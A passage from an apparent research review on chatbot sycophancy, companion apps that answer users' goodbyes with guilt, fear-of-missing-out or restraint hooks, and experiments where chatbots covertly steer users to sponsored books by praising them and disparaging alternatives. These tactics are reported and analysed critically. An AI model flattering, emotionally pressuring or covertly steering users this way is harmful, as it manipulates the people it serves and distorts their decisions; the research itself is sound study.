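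The ceiling is o × (1 − c)/c, where o is the user's starting odds in favour of the falsehood and c is the confidence she needs. If Ruth begins 80% sure that a bad shop is good, her odds are 4 to 1 and the ceiling rises to about 4%. If she begins undecided but would sign a lease at 75% confidence, it rises to 33%. However, an impartial chatbot would also take 30% of undecided users past 75% confidence at some point, so flattery could add little even in that case.

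Chandra and colleagues compare their result to "Bayesian persuasion", which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. A prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers and presents evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

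The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because acquitting everyone and following the evidence both give the right verdict in 70 cases. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows that this holds in general. The prosecutor succeeds because the judge's threshold for conviction is low. If half the defendants were guilty and the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most one innocent person convicted for every 99 guilty ones, the same limit as for Ruth. The comparison correctly shows that a persuader can still influence people who know its strategy, but it gives no reason to expect many informed users to become 99% sure of something false.

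### What real users would need to know

The informed user's protection depends on a fairly accurate estimate of π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, and a warning that a chatbot may flatter does not give her one. Suppose Ruth believes that a fifth of the replies are sycophantic when half of them are, and never revises her estimate. She multiplies her odds by 1.31 each time the chatbot agrees with her. Over ten rounds in which she says a bad shop would make money, her odds in its favour nearly double. The replies would stop pulling her the wrong way only if she put π at about 0.4 or more. Someone can therefore know about sycophancy, reason correctly from what she knows, and still drift towards a false belief.

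Some people seem to make roughly the right allowance for a chatbot's bias toward their views. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet the gap between people with opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. Naive users in Chandra's model would have moved apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann surveyed for the study expected the participants to do so too.

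When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, it no longer detectably narrowed the gap. This is consistent with people allowing for the usual amount of flattery but not for unexpected extra flattery. The usual chatbot also narrowed the gap less among people who used AI less than once a week, who may have had less chance to learn how much it flatters. This explanation rests on exploratory comparisons, and the conversations lasted no more than four minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may have more effect on matters tied to a person's identity.

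People also update their beliefs less mechanically than the user in the model. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received an AI recommendation left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases, mostly when that belief already fitted the recommendation. If people treat agreement from a chatbot the same way, their confidence, unlike a naive user's, may not grow with every agreeable reply.

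Real chatbots can be more dangerous than the model's chatbot in other respects. The model's chatbot has a fixed π. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later model, by Gallacher, in which sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction and speeds up the spiral. A user who assumes a constant π would be wrong about such a chatbot, and the 1% ceiling would no longer apply.

The simulated chatbot also responds only to the user's latest opinion. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Over time, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes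 a user who brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence against its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something suppressed. Chandra's simulation doesn't include outside evidence from the user or a way for the chatbot to frighten them.

The model can explain how a false belief could grow in someone who is neither lazy nor irrational, provided she underestimates the flattery. It can't show how often this happens, or that it happened to Torres and Brooks, but it suggests one reason why suspicion might have come too late for them. The ideal user remembers every reply and reinterprets all of them as she learns about the chatbot. If Ruth has had twelve agreements in a row and then discovers that π is 0.5, she should reduce her confidence from over 99% to about 83%. If she only discounts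 later replies, she will still be more than 99% sure.

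## Whether users who see the tactics stop using the chatbot

A user who sees that her chatbot flatters her, or keeps trying to prolong the conversation, can close the window or cancel her subscription instead of working out how far to discount each reply. But in the experiment with warning banners, people who had just read that the chatbot might flatter them were only slightly less inclined to use it again. Some users try to leave and get drawn back in, while others see the flattery and want to stay.

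### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the rate could pass 50% in long conversations. A farewell is useful to a company because it shows that the user is about to leave while the chatbot still has time to reply.

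The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five apps.

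They found none in the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation. It was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but one example isn't enough to tell whether its business model is the reason.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

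| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Suggests that the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% |
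| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

When Ruth says she is going to bed and her chatbot offers three names for her shop, the chatbot is using fear of missing out. The audit can't show whether anyone intended such replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions, training for engagement or accidents of training.

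### How long the tactics keep people

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants then had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or used one of five tactics, in words taken from the real apps. Participants could end the conversation at once with a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for those minutes but didn't know this in advance.

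After the neutral reply, participants sent 0.23 further messages on average and left within about 16 seconds. When Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. That is about 16 times as many messages, largely because the neutral figure is so close to zero. An extra 82 seconds matters little once, but an app can use the same tactic every time a user says goodbye. The other four tactics also kept people longer, with averages of 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

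The effect doesn't seem to require a close relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Those who got the "before you go" hook stayed mostly because they were curious. In the second experiment, the hook raised curiosity about what Jessie was going to say from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while the expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57.

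Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not for extra time, which suggests that angry users wrote a quick protest and left. Guilt explained none of the effects. Participants rated their anger and guilt after the whole conversation, so later events may have influenced what they remembered feeling.

The researchers also read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had answered Jessie at least once after the manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. The participant was polite in 42.8%, curious in 30.5% and hostile in 14.8%, and a conversation could fit more than one description.

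These participants could have pressed the button without another word. Many seem to have followed the manners of human conversation, where people usually wait for the other person to accept a goodbye before leaving. If the reply is "You're leaving already?", the goodbye hasn't been accepted, so a polite person repeats it. When Jessie pleaded, one participant reassured it that it had "been more than enough". Another, after Jessie pretended to hold them back, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others repeated themselves to push back, with replies such as "You can't stop me".

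Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of attempts to leave. A company that counts messages would record a polite second goodbye as use of its product. The 75.4% figure excludes the people who resisted most completely, those who ignored Jessie's reply and pressed the button. It also weights each tactic equally, although some drew far more replies than others.

Reactions depended on the tactic. All the coded conversations that followed the "before you go" hook showed curiosity, and only 4% showed hostility. When Jessie tried to restrain participants, 33% of the coded conversations showed hostility, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?", but 44% of the participants still answered politely.

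### Seeing manipulation and planning to quit

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app from a fictitious company. Each read one goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated how manipulative the reply was and how inclined they would be to stop using the app. Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but only three made them more inclined to quit.

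| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards, live experiment | Intention to quit (0–100), imagined app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70 |

The scores for fear of missing out and premature exit do not differ reliably from the neutral score. The tactic that kept people longest in the live experiment therefore did not measurably increase readers' wish to quit, although they saw it as manipulative. In the statistical analysis, the more manipulative a reply seemed, the more people wanted to quit, even for this tactic. Something else about the message must have offset this effect, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that its polite and pleasant tone did so.

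A company that tracked both measures would learn to avoid clinging and threats but keep the teasing. Some participants in the live experiment objected to the cruder replies without prompting. On Reddit, they called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it reminded them of some former friends.

Different people took part in the two experiments, so no participant both rated a reply as manipulative and decided whether to stay. It is therefore unknown whether people who recognised the "before you go" hook left sooner than those who didn't. Some may have recognised it and still wanted to hear what the chatbot had to say.

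The intentions to quit are also weak evidence about what real users would do. People lose nothing by giving up an imaginary app, whereas a user who has confided in a companion for a year would lose something she values. The live experiment was artificial too, in that participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to. Some might have liked to continue, and others wanted to finish and get paid. After 15 minutes, nobody had much of a bond with Jessie, so guilt could matter more in a long relationship than it did here. De Freitas and colleagues call for studies of long-term use in natural settings, and of adolescents in particular.

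### When people choose agreement

Other users do not want to stop using the chatbot. Some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed preferred a comforting reply even after recognising it as manipulative.

In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 Americans discussed a personal situation with three chatbots labelled only A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial and one raised objections. After three turns with each, 54.6% of participants wanted to continue with the supportive one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

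People who chose the supportive chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

This preference was real but uninformed, since nobody had told the participants which chatbot was sycophantic or how sycophancy can affect people's judgement. The impartial chatbot was also unlike most products, because the researchers ran its replies through a language model a second time to remove any remaining validation. Some participants may therefore have missed ordinary kindness more than agreement. The researchers conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough to protect them.

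Users' preference for one chatbot over another may reveal little about how much each influences them. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the accuracy-first chatbot an average of 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one. Yet people changed their stated opinion in 36 to 39% of policy discussions whichever version they used, and their emails improved by a similar amount with each, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale.

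People who used the less popular version talked to it at least as much as the other groups talked to theirs, averaging 3.6 exchanges per policy discussion compared with 3.3 to 3.4. But participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges, so the experiment can't show whether someone at home would close a chatbot they found disrespectful.

### Whether people want ever more flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides evidence that people do not choose whichever chatbot flatters them most. If they did, competition would push companies towards chatbots that distort decisions more and more. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after chatting with an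 ordinary one, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot tended overall to bring people with opposite leanings closer together, and this effect was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about what to pay for two bags of coffee, showed a comparable movement apart.

After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, so the answers could have consequences. Participants chose the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one. They also rated it less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, and the difference in choices is only marginally significant, but they make a strong preference for extra flattery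 unlikely.

Participants also wanted the chatbot's help more for complicated problems and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones, so they weren't seeking it mainly where it would distort their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this bias had not grown since 2024.

The three studies offered people different comparisons. The 54.6% who chose the supportive chatbot compared it with one that gave no validation and one that argued with them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an already flattering chatbot with one that flattered more. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the ordinary and the openly sycophantic versions similar ratings. People may therefore want a moderate amount of agreement and care little for more. If so, a company that followed its users'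 preferences would have no reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there.

The subject matter may also explain some of the difference, since someone choosing an investment has less pride at stake than someone describing trouble with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann's results make it unlikely that sycophantic advice distorts most decisions, but they don't show that Ruth can safely ask a chatbot about her shop.

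### Effects over several weeks

People might tire of flattery over time. The researchers who offered the three-way choice also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group used no chatbot for the study. The others had 12 conversations with a supportive, impartial or challenging chatbot about situations where they were considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

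Although the supportive chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, its users felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and they did not tire of it. The gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the impartial chatbot. This difference appeared early and persisted.

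Users of the supportive chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. This measure was exploratory. If the difference is real, users would find it hard to notice, because someone who feels slightly less satisfied with her friends has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot.

About 84% of participants in the chatbot groups completed all 12 sessions, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Since participants received a bonus for finishing, this isn't good evidence about who would have continued by choice.

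In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people tired of a related behaviour, "relationship-seeking". They adjusted a model's internal activity to increase or reduce this behaviour in a chatbot. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

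At the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they felt sadder when conversations with them ended, by about 6 points over the month, and this difference grew over the weeks. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, although the month of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health.

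Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. The sadness may have a milder explanation, because it rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine. As with agreement, people preferred moderately relationship-seeking versions to the most intense ones.

Over time, the Americans who used the supportive chatbot felt more understood, while the British participants in the other experiment felt less understood, with the fastest decline among those using the relationship-seeking versions. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than displays of affection do, but the two experiments also used different chatbots, topics and questions.

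### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users strongly wanted to keep GPT-4o, which had gained a reputation for flattery from its April 2025 update. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored access within days. In February 2026, it retired the model from ChatGPT for good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

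Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user, whose chatbot was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) similarly compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning".

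In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings.

Neither Lai nor Wu recorded whether the protesters thought GPT-4o flattered them. Users who praised its empathy may have been describing replies that others would call sycophantic, or a quality unrelated to flattery. People who had built their work around the model also had practical reasons to keep it.

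The protesters were also a small and vocal group. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. We can't tell from that figure how many would have stayed with GPT-4o if it had remained the default, since many people probably use whichever model opens first.

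The protest also shows that reactance, or irritation at being pushed, doesn't always turn users against a flattering chatbot. In Lai's sample, 16 of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" (52%) demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. These users were irritated at the company for taking away an agreeable chatbot. But 31 posts is a small group, and people who write about force may simply be more likely to write about rights.

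### Telling a preference from a failure to resist

A user fails to resist a tactic when it makes her act or think contrary to her own aims. She may have meant to go to bed but kept chatting, or wanted a sober estimate of her shop's chances and come away with an inflated one. She has an informed preference if she would still choose the chatbot's behaviour knowing what it is and what she loses by it. Both could be true of Ruth, who might reasonably enjoy the encouragement but also let it lead her into signing a lease unwisely.

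Usage records can't separate the two, and neither could Meta's engagement figures. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before the tactic reached them. Suppose they show 100 users of a companion app some "before you go" hooks at midday, explain how much longer such hooks keep people chatting, and ask whether to allow them. Sixty say no and 40 say yes. With everyone's consent, the researchers then use the hooks on all 100 that night. After saying goodnight, 30 of the 60 who said no and 30 of the 40 who said yes stay on.

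The app's records would show that 60 people stayed. Thirty of them had asked for no hooks, so they probably failed to resist, while the other 30 got what they had chosen. But a decision made at midday isn't necessarily wiser than one made at night, and some who refused the hooks may be glad they stayed, so the researchers should ask again the next morning. If someone objected beforehand and regrets it afterwards, it is hard to say she preferred to stay the extra half-hour.

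To test this for agreement, researchers could repeat the three-way choice after showing participants how each chatbot answers both sides of the same quarrel and describing the possible effect on satisfaction with friends. If far fewer than 54.6% then chose the supportive chatbot, much of its popularity would have depended on people not knowing these things. If the share held up, researchers would still have to check whether participants judged their own plans as soberly as people who had used the impartial chatbot, because someone who does so and enjoys the praise loses nothing by staying.

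By these standards, the people who kept saying goodbye to Jessie are the closest example of a failure to resist, because most of them repeated that they wanted to go and the hook did not make continuing seem more enjoyable. But the researchers had told them to say goodbye, so even this evidence is incomplete. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants come closest to showing a harmless preference, because the ordinary chatbot they were mostly happy to use again also made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer.

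The GPT-4o protesters are harder to classify. Many had used the model for months, compared it with its successor and argued for it in public, so they knew more about their choice than participants who had tried three chatbots for three turns each. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. If so, the chatbot may have partly created their preference for it. Kirk and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible. They assigned chatbot versions at random, and the relationship-seeking ones increased people's interest in AI companionship.

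Even if repeated use created a user's preference for a chatbot, that would not be enough to dismiss it, because people acquire many of their tastes, and most of their friendships, in the same way. It would be more informative to test whether the preference survives a break. Researchers could pay a random half of a companion app's willing users to stop using it for a month, then let everyone choose freely. If most of those who took the break stayed away and were glad they had, habit had probably kept them using the app. If they returned as often as the others continued, it would be much harder to argue that they had merely failed to resist, because they would have chosen the app knowing what it does and how a month without it felt.

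## Labels on paid content in advertising and in chatbots

Chatbot users may want to know which suggestions a company has paid for. Newspapers, search engines and influencers mark paid content with labels such as "Sponsored", and some chatbots now do too. Such a label is one kind of disclosure, a notice that content is paid for, that the speaker is an AI, or that it may be biased.

A label can help people recognise an advertisement. It can also change what they think of the brand or publisher and what they choose, but these effects don't always occur together. Ruth might see from a label that a wax supplier has paid to appear below her chatbot's answer, think slightly less of the supplier, and still order from it.

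### Labels on articles and warnings from advisers

Many readers don't recognise an advertisement that looks like an article. In *Going Native*, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed 242 people an advertisement made to look like a news story, and varied the position and wording of its label. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label contained a plain word such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the story instead of at the top. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked readers' eyes and found that position mattered because it affected whether people looked at the label. Those who recognised the advertising generally thought less of it.

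Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. On average, labels increased recognition and made people think more about the persuader's motives. They also made people view the brand less favourably and find the message and its source less credible.

A label also makes little difference when people can already see the intention behind the content, but it changes their responses when it reveals an intention they had not suspected. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) draw this conclusion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* from a 2017 study of sponsored Facebook posts.

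A chatbot that recommends products resembles an adviser more than a newspaper page, and disclosure can affect how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a figure. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

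Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the recipient didn't know about the payment, and about $24 when the recipient did. Recipients who knew discounted the advice by about $6, compared with about $3 among those who didn't. This extra $3 discount was smaller than the $4 increase in the advice, so the recipients who knew made higher and less accurate final estimates.

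Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. A chatbot has no conscience to ease, but training could still lead it to exaggerate in the same way. If a company trained its chatbot to sell, and labels made customers discount its praise, the training would favour stronger praise that still sold the product.

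### Five ways to offer a free book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether labels change what people choose when a chatbot is promoting products. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States pick one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers made a fifth of the books on display "sponsored" at random, so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

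- Search: a conventional search page put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten, without a label.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to steer people strongly towards sponsored books without revealing this.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same task, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried the label "Sponsored".
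- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ reliably between them. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed bias then picked out the books the system seemed to favour.

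| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Average share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

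Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting these books first made little difference on the search page or in the neutral chat. Having the chatbot argue for them raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chat.

Labels and a warning lowered that share by 5.7 points, or about a sixth of the increase. The reduction isn't statistically reliable. After correction for the number of comparisons, its 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they could have removed over two-fifths of the increase or none of it. The researchers also tested the labelled version in a separate study, two weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the two groups of participants could have hidden or exaggerated their effect.

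The labels did not detectably change people's opinion of the service either. Participants rated their experience 4.03 out of 5 with labels and 4.16 without, and were equally confident that their book would suit them. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues combined, labels tended to damage a brand's reputation. In this study, they made people more likely to report bias but had no reliable effect on opinion or choice.

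Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence more than the label did. To avoid suspicion, the models toned down their sales talk, and the share of sponsored choices fell to 40.7%, still 14 points above the neutral chat. The share of people who reported bias was no longer distinguishable from the neutral chat's. A company would therefore have kept most of the extra sponsored choices if it labelled its products and persuaded as hard as it liked, but less than half if it hid its steering.

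### How many people noticed

The detection score for ordinary persuasion comes from two other figures in the table. 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, so the average for the whole group is 22.3% × 80.1%, or about 18%.

Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that fewer than one in five participants identified the promoted products, but the score is an average, not a count of people. Someone who named two books as sponsored and was right about one scored 50%. Someone who saw three sponsored books and named just one of them scored 100%. The score therefore measures what share of the books people named were sponsored, but not how many sponsored books they missed.

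Some of those who reported bias may have been guessing. In the neutral chat, where the only promotion was the order of the books, 10.7% reported bias, and most of them named the wrong books. If about that many people would have reported bias whatever the chatbot did, the persuasion itself made only about 12 more people in 100 suspicious.

Even so, the figures suggest that the chatbot swayed at least 12 people in 100 without their noticing. Judging by the difference from the neutral chat, persuasion changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100, but only about 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if the chatbot swayed all 22, that leaves at least 12 who noticed nothing. These figures have margins of error, but the true number is probably higher, because some of the people who noticed must have chosen freely.

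The overall percentages do not show whether noticing bias helped people resist it. In the labelled version, 39.9% reported bias and 55.5% chose a sponsored book. Because these add up to less than 100%, everyone who noticed could have chosen an unsponsored book, but they could also have chosen sponsored books as often as everyone else. Researchers would need to compare the choices of people who noticed with those of people who did not. Even then, people who noticed might differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Participants were also asked about bias after choosing, when those who had picked a sponsored book might not have wanted to think that the chatbot had steered them.

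Six in ten people in the labelled group reported no bias, which is surprising because they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the word "Sponsored" but did not connect it to the way the chatbot was arguing. Another possible explanation is that the question asked about bias, and participants might regard openly labelled promotion as advertising rather than bias. Asking separately whether they remembered the label would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

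### Criticism that the label does not cover

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making unsponsored ones sound less attractive. The researchers identified 11 tactics and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. In the persuasion version, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and described them in flat, minimal terms 42 points more often. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

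The two negative tactics were the best predictors of what people chose. With the other tactics held constant, participants were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the figures are associations. They also can't show whether superlatives worked, because almost every sponsored description contained them.

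A label on the sponsored book warns readers to be sceptical of what the chatbot says about that book. But the chatbot puts caveats in its descriptions of the other books, which carry no label and look like independent advice. Suppose a reader given neutral descriptions would rate the sponsored book 6 out of 10 and another book 7. The chatbot's praise raises the sponsored book to 8, and its remark that some readers find the other book slow lowers that book to 5. If the reader sees the label and fully discounts the praise, the sponsored book returns to 6 but still ranks above the other book, which stays at 5.

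Flat descriptions are even harder to notice than caveats, because a dull description of a good book contains no claim to dispute. The chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and a reader could easily conclude that the book with the longer description was more interesting.

The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without the label, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Cain's advisers, by contrast, exaggerated more after a disclosure. But the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade as strongly as they could in both versions, so they may have had little room to push harder.

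Users can make it harder for a chatbot to neglect alternatives by asking for the same facts about each option. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request for a table of about 30 tokens (roughly two dozen words) defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. The paper builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Neither test measured what people buy. A chatbot can still select which facts to include in a table, but a missing price or rating leaves a visible gap.

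### What people did after learning about the sponsorship

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. They made this choice twice, before and after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, for example from 37.6% to 32.4% in the unlabelled one. In the search version it fell by 1.2 points, not a reliable change.

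Salvi and colleagues regard these effects as modest and conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the fall looks larger when measured only among people who had at first kept their book. In the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 of about 152 such people, or about one in six, switched to the money, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

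The first choice is also weak evidence that participants strongly wanted that book. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet over 60% of participants preferred a single dollar to a book. People who care so little about a book may be easy to steer towards another one, and following the chatbot's advice didn't cost them more. The experiment shows that a chatbot can easily change a low-stakes choice, but not how many people would be persuaded by the same sales talk to choose a more expensive laptop or a worse loan, where they would have more reason to compare.

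### An early test of advertisements inside replies

Two years earlier, in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that placed advertisements inside its replies. It ran on OpenAI's models and guessed the user's interests and personality from the conversation. It then mentioned a product related to the topic, so a question about a holiday could lead to a plug for a travel company. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements or one with a disclosure.

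Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any advertisements. People generally saw that the chatbot had named products, but did not always consider this advertising. The disclosure was in the bottom right corner of the screen, and very few people clicked on it. Several asked the chatbot about the advertisements or how it made money. A notice may therefore work better if the chatbot can give a reliable explanation of it when asked.

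Participants in Tang's experiment found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies without any. When the advertisements were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Labels commonly affect opinion in this way, which gives companies a reason to make them easy to miss. Tang's results now have mostly historical value, since the models are several generations old and the experiment predates the large assistants' established advertising formats. But Salvi and colleagues found something similar with newer models, when most people in their labelled group reported no bias.

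### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Commercial influence can also be broader than promoting a particular product. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or in the user's interest. Commercial influence was one of five kinds of incentive. In its harmful version, the chatbot steered people towards premium or sponsored products and unnecessary spending, and in the helpful version it pointed out cheaper options.

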